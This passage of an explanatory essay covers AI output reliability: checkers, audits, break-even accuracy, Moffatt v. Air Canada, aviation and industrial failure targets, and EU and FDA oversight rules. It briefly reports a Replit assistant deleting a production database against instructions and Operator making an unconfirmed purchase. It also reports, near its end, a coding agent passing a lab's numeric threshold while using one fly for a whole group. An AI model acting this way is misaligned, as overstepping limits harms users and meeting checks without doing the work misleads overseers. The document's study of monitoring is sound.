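| TriviaQA | 80.5%, 83.3% | 33%, 20% | 0.29, 0.28 |
| DeepMind Mathematics | 93.8%, 96.7% | 26%, 14% | 0.27, 0.26 |

Routing saved little money compared with a single checker, but it let through far fewer wrong answers. The single checkers used Kiyani and colleagues' method and still missed the 20% target on every dataset. This doesn't contradict the proof, because each run had at most 3,000 answers and the margin was wide.

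Some of the improvement probably came from the agreement signal, which the single checkers didn't have. On MATH, the weak checkers gave even wrong answers an average score of about 0.83, so their scores alone were not very informative. The experiments don't separate the effect of agreement from that of routing. On MATH and TriviaQA, the strong check was just another model, GPT-4o, which can also be wrong.

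### Errors that nobody escalates

These methods catch an error only if something about the output looks doubtful. Rajput and colleagues measured how often wrong answers look fine. Qwen models of different sizes answered school mathematics problems, and GPT-4o-mini judged their work without seeing the correct answers. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest model and 55% of those from a model 28 times as large. Iyengar found the same pattern with software tests.

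On hard competition problems, GPT-4o-mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers, while GPT-4.1, a stronger judge, accepted about 5%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers, which would then go to an expensive model. The small model got 39% of the problems wrong, so even a perfect judge would have rejected 39% of its answers. Rajput and colleagues therefore put too much of the blame on the judge when they conclude that removing its blind spot cancels the savings.

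An operator who relies on the judge for quality figures may not notice the errors it misses. In another experiment, the researchers repeatedly trained a model on corrected versions of the answers that GPT-4o-mini had rejected. Throughout the experiment, about 3% of the answers delivered to users were wrong according to GPT-4o-mini. The true figure ranged from 14% to 32%, because the training made the model worse. This was a single training run, but the true error rate was about 13% even without training.

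### Checks that aren't worth buying

An agent that decides when to request a check may also request too many. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models simulated work with unreliable partners and stated all the costs and probabilities, so that the best decision could be calculated. In 74 scenarios, the model could pay to test a partner before the work began, and testing was worth the price in 42 of them.

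In the other 32 scenarios, six of the seven models often bought tests anyway. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Of the 108 unnecessary tests, 61 would have been useless even if free, because no result could have improved the later decisions. Similarly, a contract review is useless to a manager who will have the contract redrafted whatever the reviewer finds. In one scenario, a test costing 0.30 reduced the expected loss by only 0.046.

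Some models also skipped useful tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 8 of the 42 scenarios where testing was worthwhile. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at every stage in 97% of the study's 324 scenarios, so not all models have this problem. Real work is harder in one respect, because nobody gives the agent the probabilities.

### What text alone can reveal

Most users see only a model's text, including any confidence it states. Mason and Anand (2026) argue in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* that users can't tell from text alone whether a model is being honest about what it knows. They call a model honest if it gives the correct answer when there is one and declines to answer when there isn't.

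One of the two proofs uses a question about what a 2021 study by a Dr. Yamamoto concluded. The study exists in one possible world but not in another. A model that sees only the question must give each response with the same probability in both worlds. To be honest 90% of the time in each, it would have to give the conclusion with 90% probability and decline with 90% probability, which is impossible. This assumes that the model is identical in both worlds. But if the study existed, the training text might well mention it, and the model would then be different. The proof therefore matters mainly for facts that leave little trace in the training text.

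The other proof assumes that the model can search documents but its supervisor can put only a fixed amount of effort into checking each answer. If checking an invented answer would take more effort than that, the supervisor sees the same text whether the answer is true or false and has to reward it equally. Training then can't teach the model to tell the two cases apart, and adding supervisors who read the same text doesn't help. The assumption fails when checking is easy, as it is for invented court cases, or when the supervisor checks a few random answers thoroughly instead of putting the same small effort into each.

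So neither proof shows that text is useless for choosing which outputs to check. Mason and Anand tested four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 200 questions, half of which had no answer. The models' stated confidence was higher on average when they were wrong, with a discrimination of 0.28 to 0.36, where 0.5 is chance. Their confidence could still help a reviewer, because checking the most confident answers first would give a discrimination of 0.64 to 0.72. Every agent in the Princeton group's GAIA tests scored above 0.5, so confidence isn't always inverted.

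Signals from inside the model did better than text. As a model generates each token, it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and entropy measures how widely it spreads them. Entropy is low if one token gets nearly all the probability and high if many tokens are about equally likely. Its discrimination was 0.757. Without any checking, 75.8% of responses were correct. The next table gives the share after checking some of them and replacing the fabrications found with a statement that the system can't answer:

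| Responses checked | Chosen by length | Chosen by entropy | Entropy plus citation lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.2% | 81.7% | 81.1% |
| 20% | 82.8% | 86.7% | 87.7% |
| 30% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 91.8% |

Checking a random 30% of responses would have reached about 83%, and even choosing by length, which needs only the text, did better. With entropy, checking 20% of responses removed about 45% of the errors, and checking 30% removed about 60%. The opening example, in which a score places 60% of errors in 20% of outputs, is somewhat optimistic compared with these results.

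Entropy measures how spread out the model's next-word probabilities are, so it can't expose a falsehood when each word had a high probability. It was lower for invented citations than for real ones, so Mason and Anand added a lookup. Companies also don't usually give customers the probabilities needed to calculate entropy.

### Random audits

In the opening example, the company reviews the 200 outputs with the most suspicious scores. It can't learn from these reviews how many errors are among the other 800. To estimate this, it could have an auditor check 100 of the 800 at random. An auditor who catches every error should find about five, which suggests 40 errors among the 800. The estimate is rough, since finding five errors in 100 is consistent with about 17 to 90 among the 800. Combining the results from four similar batches would narrow the range to about 26 to 61 per batch.

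Random audits are an inefficient way to remove errors. Auditing 100 random outputs catches about five errors, while 100 flagged outputs contain 30. In Rajput and colleagues' simulation, auditing 40% of items at random and training on the results lowered the error rate only from 25% to 22%. But a random sample includes confident errors in proportion to how common they are, so it can be used to measure the errors the score misses. A sample with known correct answers would have revealed the gap between GPT-4o-mini's 3% figure and the true error rate.

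*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) advises managers to record each output's probability of selection for audit. They need these probabilities to combine the results of targeted and random checks correctly. Suppose the company's auditor checks all 200 flagged outputs and finds 60 errors, then checks a random 100 of the other 800 and finds five. That is 65 errors in 300 outputs, or 22%. But the auditor checked only one in eight of the unflagged outputs, so each error found there counts as eight in the estimate. The corrected estimate is 60 + 40 errors in 1,000 outputs, or 10%.

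The same paper recommends a minimum audit rate for every segment of the work, because a good average can hide a weak segment. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) examined a system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as their housing, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. When an audit shifted its sampling toward likely errors, it concentrated on the weakest categories and needed fewer samples to show that the system fell short.

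Auditors miss errors too. An auditor who catches only 80% of them would find 48 errors among the company's flagged outputs and four in the random sample. The corrected estimate would then be 48 + 32, or 80 errors instead of 100. The company can estimate how many errors the auditor misses by using planted errors, as described earlier.

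## When high reliability is a requirement and when it is a benefit

A company can use an audit to estimate how many errors still reach its customers. How many errors are acceptable depends on the use. In some uses, a model below a certain accuracy does more harm than good, so high reliability is a requirement. In others, the model is already worth using, and higher reliability is a benefit.

### The argument for a requirement

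The argument that a use requires high reliability has three premises: the output takes effect before anyone can check it, errors at the present rate do more harm than the use does good, and nothing else limits the damage. If all three are true, nobody should use the model for that job until it improves.

The premise about cost can be put as a formula. Let V be the gain from a correct output and L the loss from a wrong one. Without a check, the use is worthwhile only if pV is greater than (1 − p)L, which means

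p > L / (L + V)

If a correct output saves $5 and a wrong one costs $100, the model has to be right more than 95.2% of the time to save money on average. If a wrong output costs $5,000, the threshold is 99.9%, and at $500,000 it is 99.999%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the loss from a wrong output to the saving from a correct one, so a task that saves $500 when the output is correct and costs $5,000 when it is wrong needs an accuracy of about 91%.

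### The argument for a benefit

The opposite argument also has three premises: the output is checked before it takes effect, the check catches enough of the errors, and checking costs less than doing the work. The building supplier's $1,000 quotes meet these conditions if a salesperson needs an hour to write one, because a checked quote from a model that is right 90% of the time is already cheaper than one the salesperson writes. A more accurate model would save more, but the supplier doesn't need one to start.

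High reliability can be a requirement even when a person approves every output. If the reviewer misses most errors, or if checking takes as long as doing the work, the model has to be more accurate before it is worth using.

### Three to five nines

Rabanser and colleagues argue that moderate reliability may be enough for augmentation, which is why programmers have widely adopted coding assistants despite their faults. For automation, they call reliability "a hard prerequisite for deployment".

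In the blog post that gives augmentation tools a reliability "discount", Rabanser and colleagues say they think an agent doing high-stakes autonomous work needs three to five "nines", meaning an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that level. They present these figures as their own judgment, not a measurement.

Rabanser and colleagues made this claim in answer to the objection that 99% accuracy might be good enough even if the remaining errors were completely unpredictable. The nines are the level at which they think unpredictable errors would stop mattering, not a minimum for every autonomous agent. An agent that is right 99% of the time might be acceptable if its failures were as predictable as those of the airline's first agent.

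By the formula above, the break-even accuracy is 99.9% when an error does about a thousand times as much harm as a success does good, and 99.999% when it does about a hundred thousand times as much. No single threshold therefore suits every high-stakes use. Per-task accuracy also doesn't account for the number of tasks. A model that makes one decision a minute makes 525,600 a year, so about five would be wrong at 99.999% accuracy and about 526 at 99.9%.

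### Four uses

A brainstorming tool doesn't need high reliability. The user reads the ideas anyway to choose among them, so checking them adds no work. If 18 of 20 suggested café names are poor, the user still has two good ones. Inconsistency between runs is even welcome.

For a coding assistant, high reliability is usually a benefit rather than a requirement, because a programmer reads the suggested change, tests can catch some faults, and the team can restore the old version. But this depends on what the assistant can access. Rabanser and colleagues mention an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database, the live data of a running service, despite instructions not to. Nobody reviewed the command before it ran. Removing the assistant's access to live data would have been much easier than waiting for a model that never makes this mistake.

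A customer-service bot that issues refunds acts before anyone reads its decision, so whether it needs to be highly reliable depends on how much an error would cost the company. That cost can exceed the refund. A customer who is wrongly refused may leave without complaining, and the company may never record the error. If the bot approves one customer's request and refuses another's in the same circumstances, the company may also face legal claims and lose customers' trust.

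High reliability is most clearly a requirement when a model controls an industrial plant unattended, because nobody can review each adjustment in time and a bad one could injure people. Even here, other safeguards may limit the damage. If separate equipment shuts the plant down whenever the pressure gets too high, many of the model's mistakes will halt production for a day rather than kill anyone. The model can then be less reliable, provided the shutdown equipment is very reliable.

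### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page where the airline ruled out the discount after travel.

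Moffatt also phoned the airline, and a representative estimated the reduced fare at about $380 each way (all amounts are in Canadian dollars). There is no evidence that the representative mentioned when to apply. Moffatt bought a ticket from Vancouver to Toronto for $794.98, bought a return ticket for $845.38 five days later, and applied for the discount the next day. In February 2023, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline still didn't refund the difference, and Moffatt took the claim to the tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia.

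Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. On 14 February 2024, he ordered the airline to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees.

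The decision carries limited weight. Business Law Today notes that the tribunal is not a court, and Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a lawyer's commentary, describes the ruling as a small step beyond earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model.

The case is still a good test of the argument that high reliability is a requirement. Moffatt relied on the answer and bought the tickets without checking it. The correct rule was one click away, but Moffatt had no reason to doubt the answer. A company therefore can't apply the lower reliability standard for augmentation just because its customers could in theory look things up.

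It is much less clear that the errors cost the airline more than the chatbot was worth. If every correct answer saved the airline $5 and every wrong one cost $812, the chatbot would have to be right 99.4% of the time to break even. Most wrong answers probably cost far less, since few customers go to a tribunal. Honouring the chatbot's answer would also have saved the airline the $161 in interest and fees and the work of defending the claim.

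### When the reviewer is weak

An objection to the discount is that it assumes a good reviewer. Reviewers often miss errors, and the effect on the discount can be calculated. Suppose a company wants 99.9% of the outputs it uses to be correct, and its reviewer accepts 95% of correct outputs. The accuracy it needs from the model depends on the reviewer's miss rate:

| Share of wrong outputs the reviewer accepts | Accuracy the model needs |
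|---|---|
| No reviewer | 99.9% |
| 80% | 99.88% |
| 60% | 99.84% |
| 20% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 91.3% |

The least experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment had a miss rate of about 80% on misleading cases. With a reviewer like that, the model must be almost as reliable as it would need to be with no reviewer. Even a reviewer who catches four errors in five lets the company use a model that is wrong 0.5% of the time instead of 0.1%, which lowers the required reliability by less than one nine. To use a model that is right about nine times in ten, the company needs a check that catches 99% of errors, which some software checks can do but few people can.

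This weakens the claim that review makes moderate reliability acceptable, at least where the stakes are high. It matters less for most everyday augmentation, where 98% reliability might be good enough and the user can correct the remaining errors.

### Comparison with human error

A company that rejects a model for being wrong 1% of the time may be relying on staff who are wrong 2% of the time. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argued that because surgeons make mistakes fairly often, a moderately dependable surgical robot, then only a proposal, could reduce the risk to patients. The *Moffatt* decision also contains a small arithmetic error. The parts of the reduced outbound fare add up to $464.23, not the $474.23 in the decision, and the two tickets together cost $1,640.36, not $1,630.36. By the tribunal's own method, Moffatt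 should have received $20 more.

If staff and model do the same job, the model is the better choice when

model's error rate < staff error rate + (saving per task / L)

If staff are wrong 2% of the time, the model saves $5 per task, and each error costs $100, the model can be wrong up to 7% of the time and still be worth using. If an error costs $1 million, a $5 saving makes up for almost no extra errors, so the model has to be about as accurate as the staff. On this view, an autonomous agent needs 99.9% reliability only if the people it replaces, with their supervisors and procedures, already achieve it.

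The comparison is fair only if the errors do similar harm. A clerk who misremembers a refund rule misinforms the customers they serve, while a chatbot with the wrong rule may misinform everyone who asks. A clerk would also probably stop before refunding $10,000 on a $100 ticket. Littlewood and Strigini add that even requiring that a new computer not increase risk can be ambiguous. The risk from a new alarm system depends on how it balances false alarms against missed alarms and on how well the operators know it, so there may be no common measure for comparing the old and new systems.

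The comparison can also raise the standard. If a plant's operators and safety equipment have kept serious accidents extremely rare, a model that replaces the operators has to match that record.

### Limiting the damage

A company can also make errors less harmful by capping how much the model can spend, making its actions reversible, or carrying them out in stages. It may then not need a better model or a reviewer.

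Suppose a refund bot handles 100,000 requests a month, and the payment software refuses to pay out more than a fixed amount on any one request:

| Accuracy | Errors a month | Maximum loss with a $100 cap | Maximum loss with a $10 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| 99.9% | 100 | $10,000 | $1,000 |

If the bot saves $5 of staff time per request, or $500,000 a month, it is worth using at 99% or 99.9% accuracy, with a $10 or $100 cap. If it saves only 50 cents per request, or $50,000 a month, the $100 cap is safe at 99.9% accuracy but not at 99%. Lowering the cap to $10 reduces the maximum loss as much as raising the accuracy from 99% to 99.9%, but staff then have to handle every refund above $10.

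A cap per request doesn't stop a customer from making the same request fifty times, so the company also needs a limit per customer and per month. A monthly limit of $20,000 holds however accurate the bot is. This is an important advantage over relying on accuracy, which the company can only estimate.

The limit has to be in software that the model can't override, because a model can act against its instructions, as Replit's assistant did. Rabanser and colleagues also mention a purchase that OpenAI's browsing agent Operator made without the user's confirmation. Payment caps don't prevent errors that aren't payments, such as Air Canada's chatbot misstating the rule.

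Undoing an error is useful only if someone notices it in time. If a wrong refund costs $100, reversing it costs $10 and staff notice half of them, the average loss falls only to $55. Staging actions gives people more time to notice errors. A company can hold each refund for a day before paying it, or release a software change to 1% of customers first, so that a fault caught at that stage affects 1,000 people instead of 100,000.

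Engineers in safety-critical fields have long relied on such limits. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) says that no single failure should prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely, and that one safeguard is seldom adequate. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the wider system so that it doesn't need extremely dependable software. They cite draft guidance for British nuclear plants, under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needs its shutdown system once a year and the system fails once in 10,000 demands, an accident happens on average once in 10,000 years. That calculation doesn't hold if whatever caused the emergency also disables the shutdown system, as could happen if one model controlled both the plant and the shutdown system.

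### Failure targets in aviation and industry

Advocates of very reliable AI often point to aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The current edition of the FAA's circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one acceptable way, but not the only one, to show that an aircraft's systems are safe enough. Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company, gives the upper limit in the corresponding European rules as an average probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for a catastrophic failure condition.

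According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the figure comes from an overall goal of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each may occur at most once per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

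The target can't be compared directly with a model's accuracy, because it limits catastrophes per hour, not wrong outputs per task. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) illustrates the difference with a flight computer that processes ten inputs a second and fails if any output is wrong. A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight allows an error rate of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, which is an accuracy of more than fourteen nines.

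Littlewood and Strigini point out that, when they wrote, the target also excluded software faults. They quote guidance for aviation software that deliberately set no numerical error rate, because no available method could estimate one with enough confidence. Certification depended instead on good practice and documentation, so regulators of that period did not hold flight software to a measured standard of nine nines. Littlewood and Strigini thought regulators should have done so if they measured every other risk in numbers, and considered the lack of any way to do it a reason for caution about using complex software in such roles.

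Industrial safety equipment has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and SIL 4 is the strictest. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains that the international standard IEC 61508 defines the levels in two tables. One gives the probability of failure per demand, for equipment that rarely has to act, and the other gives dangerous failures per hour, for equipment in frequent or continuous use.

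In the table for rarely used safety devices, as the equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs reproduces it, SIL 4 means a failure probability from 10⁻⁵ up to 10⁻⁴, or at most one dangerous failure in 10,000 demands. The Princeton paper gives the SIL 4 requirement as less than 10⁻⁵, which is ten times too strict for these devices. The lowest level, SIL 1, allows up to one failure in ten demands. Safety engineers can therefore use a device that works only 90% of the time, provided it is not the only safeguard. A model that controlled a plant continuously would fall under the table of hourly failure rates.

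### Showing reliability before use

If a use requires 99.9% accuracy, the company has to know that the model achieves it. Suppose the model's true error rate is e and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials produce no errors is (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.1%, this chance falls to 5% after about 3,000 trials. A company that runs 3,000 trials without an error can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. The number of trials needed is roughly 3/e:

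| Accuracy to be shown | Trials needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
| 99% | 300 |
| 99.9% | 3,000 |
| 99.99% | 30,000 |
| 99.999% | 300,000 |

If the model makes one error, the company needs about 4,700 trials to support a claim of 99.9% reliability. A model has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. A model that is wrong once in 2,000 tasks, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error.

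Littlewood and Strigini reach a bleaker-sounding result by asking how long a system will go on working. If someone starts with no relevant knowledge and sees the system run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it runs for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. Similarly, after 3,000 correct answers in a row, a model has an even chance of getting the next 3,000 all correct, but only a 3% chance of getting the next 100,000 all correct. A run of 3,000 correct answers is compatible with 99.9% accuracy, which would mean up to 100 expected errors in 100,000 requests.

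Testing takes too long to establish the reliability that the most demanding uses require. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so testers would have to run one copy for more than a million years before they could expect to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, it would still take 114 years. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing would take about 16 months.

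Many uses of language models are closer to the exception, because a company can run thousands of simulated refund requests at once and a target of three to five nines is far lower than aviation's. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that such measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in all.

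Grading the answers is harder. If an expert needs five minutes to judge each one, 300,000 answers take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work. The expert's mistakes also affect the result. If they accept half of the wrong answers, 3,000 trials without a recorded error show only that the error rate is below 0.2%. If they wrongly fail one correct answer in a thousand, even a perfect model will almost certainly appear to make an error.

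Testing the model and its check separately can take as many model outputs as testing them together. If the model is wrong 1% of the time and the check misses 1% of errors, one output in 10,000 is both wrong and accepted. Showing that the check misses less than 1% of errors takes about 300 wrong outputs without a miss, and the model has to produce 30,000 outputs to supply them, the same number needed to test the two together. Testing the check on planted errors would take less work, if they resemble real ones. The company also can't assume that several checks fail independently. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment with 27 versions of one program and a million test inputs, in which versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

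A good record with earlier models is only weak evidence that the next one will be reliable. In Littlewood and Strigini's analysis, if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes this is 86%, which is far too low to justify skipping the tests.

The test cases also have to resemble the real work. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another. The most realistic trials come from actual use, so a company can begin with augmentation and have staff approve every refund. At 100,000 requests a month, it would have 3,000 trials in about a day and 300,000 in three months. If the supplier replaces the model during that time, the company has to start counting again, because the earlier trials tested a different model.

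## How law and deployers divide the burden between model and reviewer

A company can choose how to split the work between model and reviewer, for example by having staff approve every refund while it tests a bot. In some fields, the law sets part of that split. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have both an accurate model and effective human oversight. US law on medical software lets a developer avoid device regulation if, among other conditions, a health professional can review the basis for each recommendation.

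### Accuracy and oversight in the EU AI Act

High-risk systems under the EU AI Act include those for certain sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit assessment. They also include AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes the provider, which supplies the system, from the deployer, which uses it.

The European Commission's *Article 15* sets the rule for the model, requiring a high-risk system to maintain an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The provider must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through a backup or fail-safe plan.

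Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy. This is reasonable, because the accuracy a use needs depends on how much harm an error would do, but it leaves providers unsure what a regulator will accept. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the provisions on both. A deployer also can't tell from a declared accuracy of 90% whether the system fails on the same tasks every time or at random.

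The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, particularly to deal with risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. Article 15 concerns the model's accuracy p in the formula for residual error, and Article 14 concerns the reviewer's miss rate f, although neither article requires anyone to measure f.

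The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. An undated forum post, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, argues that people trust a more accurate system more and so detect fewer of its failures. It says Article 14 doesn't acknowledge this problem, although the current text does acknowledge over-reliance. Awareness may not be enough, however. The physicians who had completed a course on AI still reasoned less accurately when researchers inserted errors into the AI's advice.

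The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database. The deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The reason, according to a recital to the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is that a wrong match can have significant consequences for the person identified.

The value of the second person depends on whether the two make different mistakes. Suppose 10% of proposed matches are wrong, and each reviewer accepts 95% of correct matches and 20% of wrong ones. With one reviewer, 2.3% of accepted matches are wrong. With two independent reviewers who must both accept a match, 0.5% are wrong. But a close lookalike may fool both. If the second reviewer accepts 60% of the wrong matches that fooled the first, the figure rises to 1.5%. The second check also raises the share of correct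 matches rejected from 5% to almost 10%.

The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum when it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match can do serious harm in all of these areas.

None of these duties applies yet. The AI Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the start date for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. For AI in regulated products, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* gives the start date as 2 August 2028.

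### Independent review in US medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as a medical device. Since 2016, the law has excluded certain software that helps health professionals make decisions about patients. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, dates from 29 January 2026 and is not binding. It lists four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

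1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a continuous heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It is meant to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

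A developer therefore can't avoid regulation just by making its software's output reviewable. Software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram is a device, however clear its explanations are. Software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify for the exclusion either.

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers identify the information the software uses and explain in plain language how they built and tested it. The software should also show how its reasoning applies to the patient and point out missing data. Two examples in the guidance, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) transcribes, show where the line falls:

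| | Treatment options for kidney failure | Follow-up options after a mammogram |
|---|---|---|
| Result on the fourth criterion | Passes | Fails |
| Urgent decision | No | No |
| Information used | Clearly identified, with gaps noted | Not adequately disclosed |
| Basis of the advice | Named practice guidelines | An algorithm trained on 100,000 cases, with too little detail about the data |
| Link to the patient | Shows how the patient matches the guidelines | Doesn't show which factors mattered most |

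The mammogram tool reads the radiologist's report, not the image, so it meets the first criterion. Both tools give a list of options to a professional who has the time and training to judge them. But a kidney specialist can look up the guideline and compare it with the patient's results, while a doctor using the mammogram tool has to trust its ranking of factors.

The guidance sets no minimum accuracy for the fourth criterion, although it recommends that developers describe their test results. A reviewable tool that is right 80% of the time can therefore meet the criterion when an opaque tool that is right 99% of the time does not.

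Urgency can also make software fail the fourth criterion. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, an FDA presentation, compare two tools that estimate the risk of events such as heart attacks. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against a tool that estimates a patient's future risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. A tool that predicts such an event in the next 24 hours fails the criterion because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the prediction. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't defined when a decision is time-critical.

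Language models don't fit this test neatly. A doctor can't see how a model turned a patient's notes into a suggestion, and the model's explanation may be wrong. But the doctor can read a guideline the model quotes and check whether the patient meets its conditions, so a developer could make the model's advice reviewable by linking each suggestion to a source.

The criterion concerns whether the software is designed to let doctors review its advice, so the kidney tool could meet it even if doctors accepted every recommendation without looking at the guideline. The FDA says developers may sometimes need to test whether users can review the advice, but it doesn't require such tests for every product.

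The two designs also give developers different incentives. In the US, a developer who makes suitable software easier to check may avoid device regulation. Under the EU Act, a provider of a high-risk system must meet Article 15 however good the oversight is. The EU approach gives more protection if reviewers are weak, while the US approach could encourage tools that are easier to check, which would reduce both review time and the miss rate.

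### The objection that people can't do the job

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies and argues that they depend on the untested assumption that people can oversee an algorithm effectively, when the evidence suggests they can't. The policies make matters worse because an agency that has appointed a reviewer feels free to use a faulty algorithm, and the agency and its supplier can avoid responsibility for the harm.

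*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, raises a similar concern about AI agents. It uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. A benefits officer with two minutes to approve each decision is an example. The officer's signature makes the decision look like a human one, but two minutes may not be enough to check whether the algorithm used the right income.

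The evidence in earlier sections supports part of Green's argument. Reviewers often accept wrong advice, and people who know less than the model can make its answers worse. But human oversight can work, as the Swedish breast-screening trial shows by having people and software work well together. The miss rate varies with the task, the reviewer and the time available, and a rule that only requires a human reviewer does not account for this variation.

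The law can specify what the reviewer needs. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that oversight depends on the reviewer having enough "AI literacy, training and authority". Passi and Singh add that a reviewer must be able to see what the system is doing and step in early enough to matter. These conditions are sensible, but meeting them doesn't prove that the reviewer catches errors.

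Another reply is that human review under Article 14 isn't the only safeguard, since Article 15 requires the system itself to be accurate. This makes a weak reviewer less dangerous, but it doesn't answer Green's point about false security, because a provider might settle for a lower "appropriate" accuracy if it assumes a person will catch the remaining errors.

Under Green's proposal, before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and present evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency would need democratic approval.

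Suppose an agency wants to use an algorithm that is right 95% of the time, and officers would accept 95% of its correct decisions. If the agency assumes that officers miss 20% of errors, it expects 1.1% of accepted decisions to be wrong. If a trial shows that they miss 60%, the figure rises to 3.2%. The agency might then improve the algorithm, give officers more time or drop the project, which it would have had no reason to do based on the assumption alone.

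A useful trial need not be large, which limits its cost. If officers miss 20 of 100 planted errors, their true miss rate is probably between 13% and 29%, a range narrow enough to rule out 60%. A harder problem than cost is that officers who know they are in a trial may read more carefully than they will a year later, so the agency would have to repeat the test during ordinary work.

Human oversight can still help when reviewers catch few errors. An officer can listen to an applicant who disputes a decision and reverse it, even if the officer would never have found the error alone. That is a reason to keep a person available for appeals, but not to count that person as a check on every decision.

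### Tests before launch

Passi and Singh observed a computational biology lab where researchers test coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary laboratory tasks. The researchers build repeatable tasks, run the agents and inspect the results. They are specialists whose job is to find failures, so they probably notice more than ordinary users would. A study of one lab also can't show how common these problems are elsewhere.

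The lab uses numerical thresholds to decide whether an agent has passed. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a light was on and when it was off. The agent was supposed to calculate the averages for each fly, then average those across the group. Its final figures fell within the permitted range, so it passed. When the researchers checked its method, they found it had used a single fly to represent the whole group.

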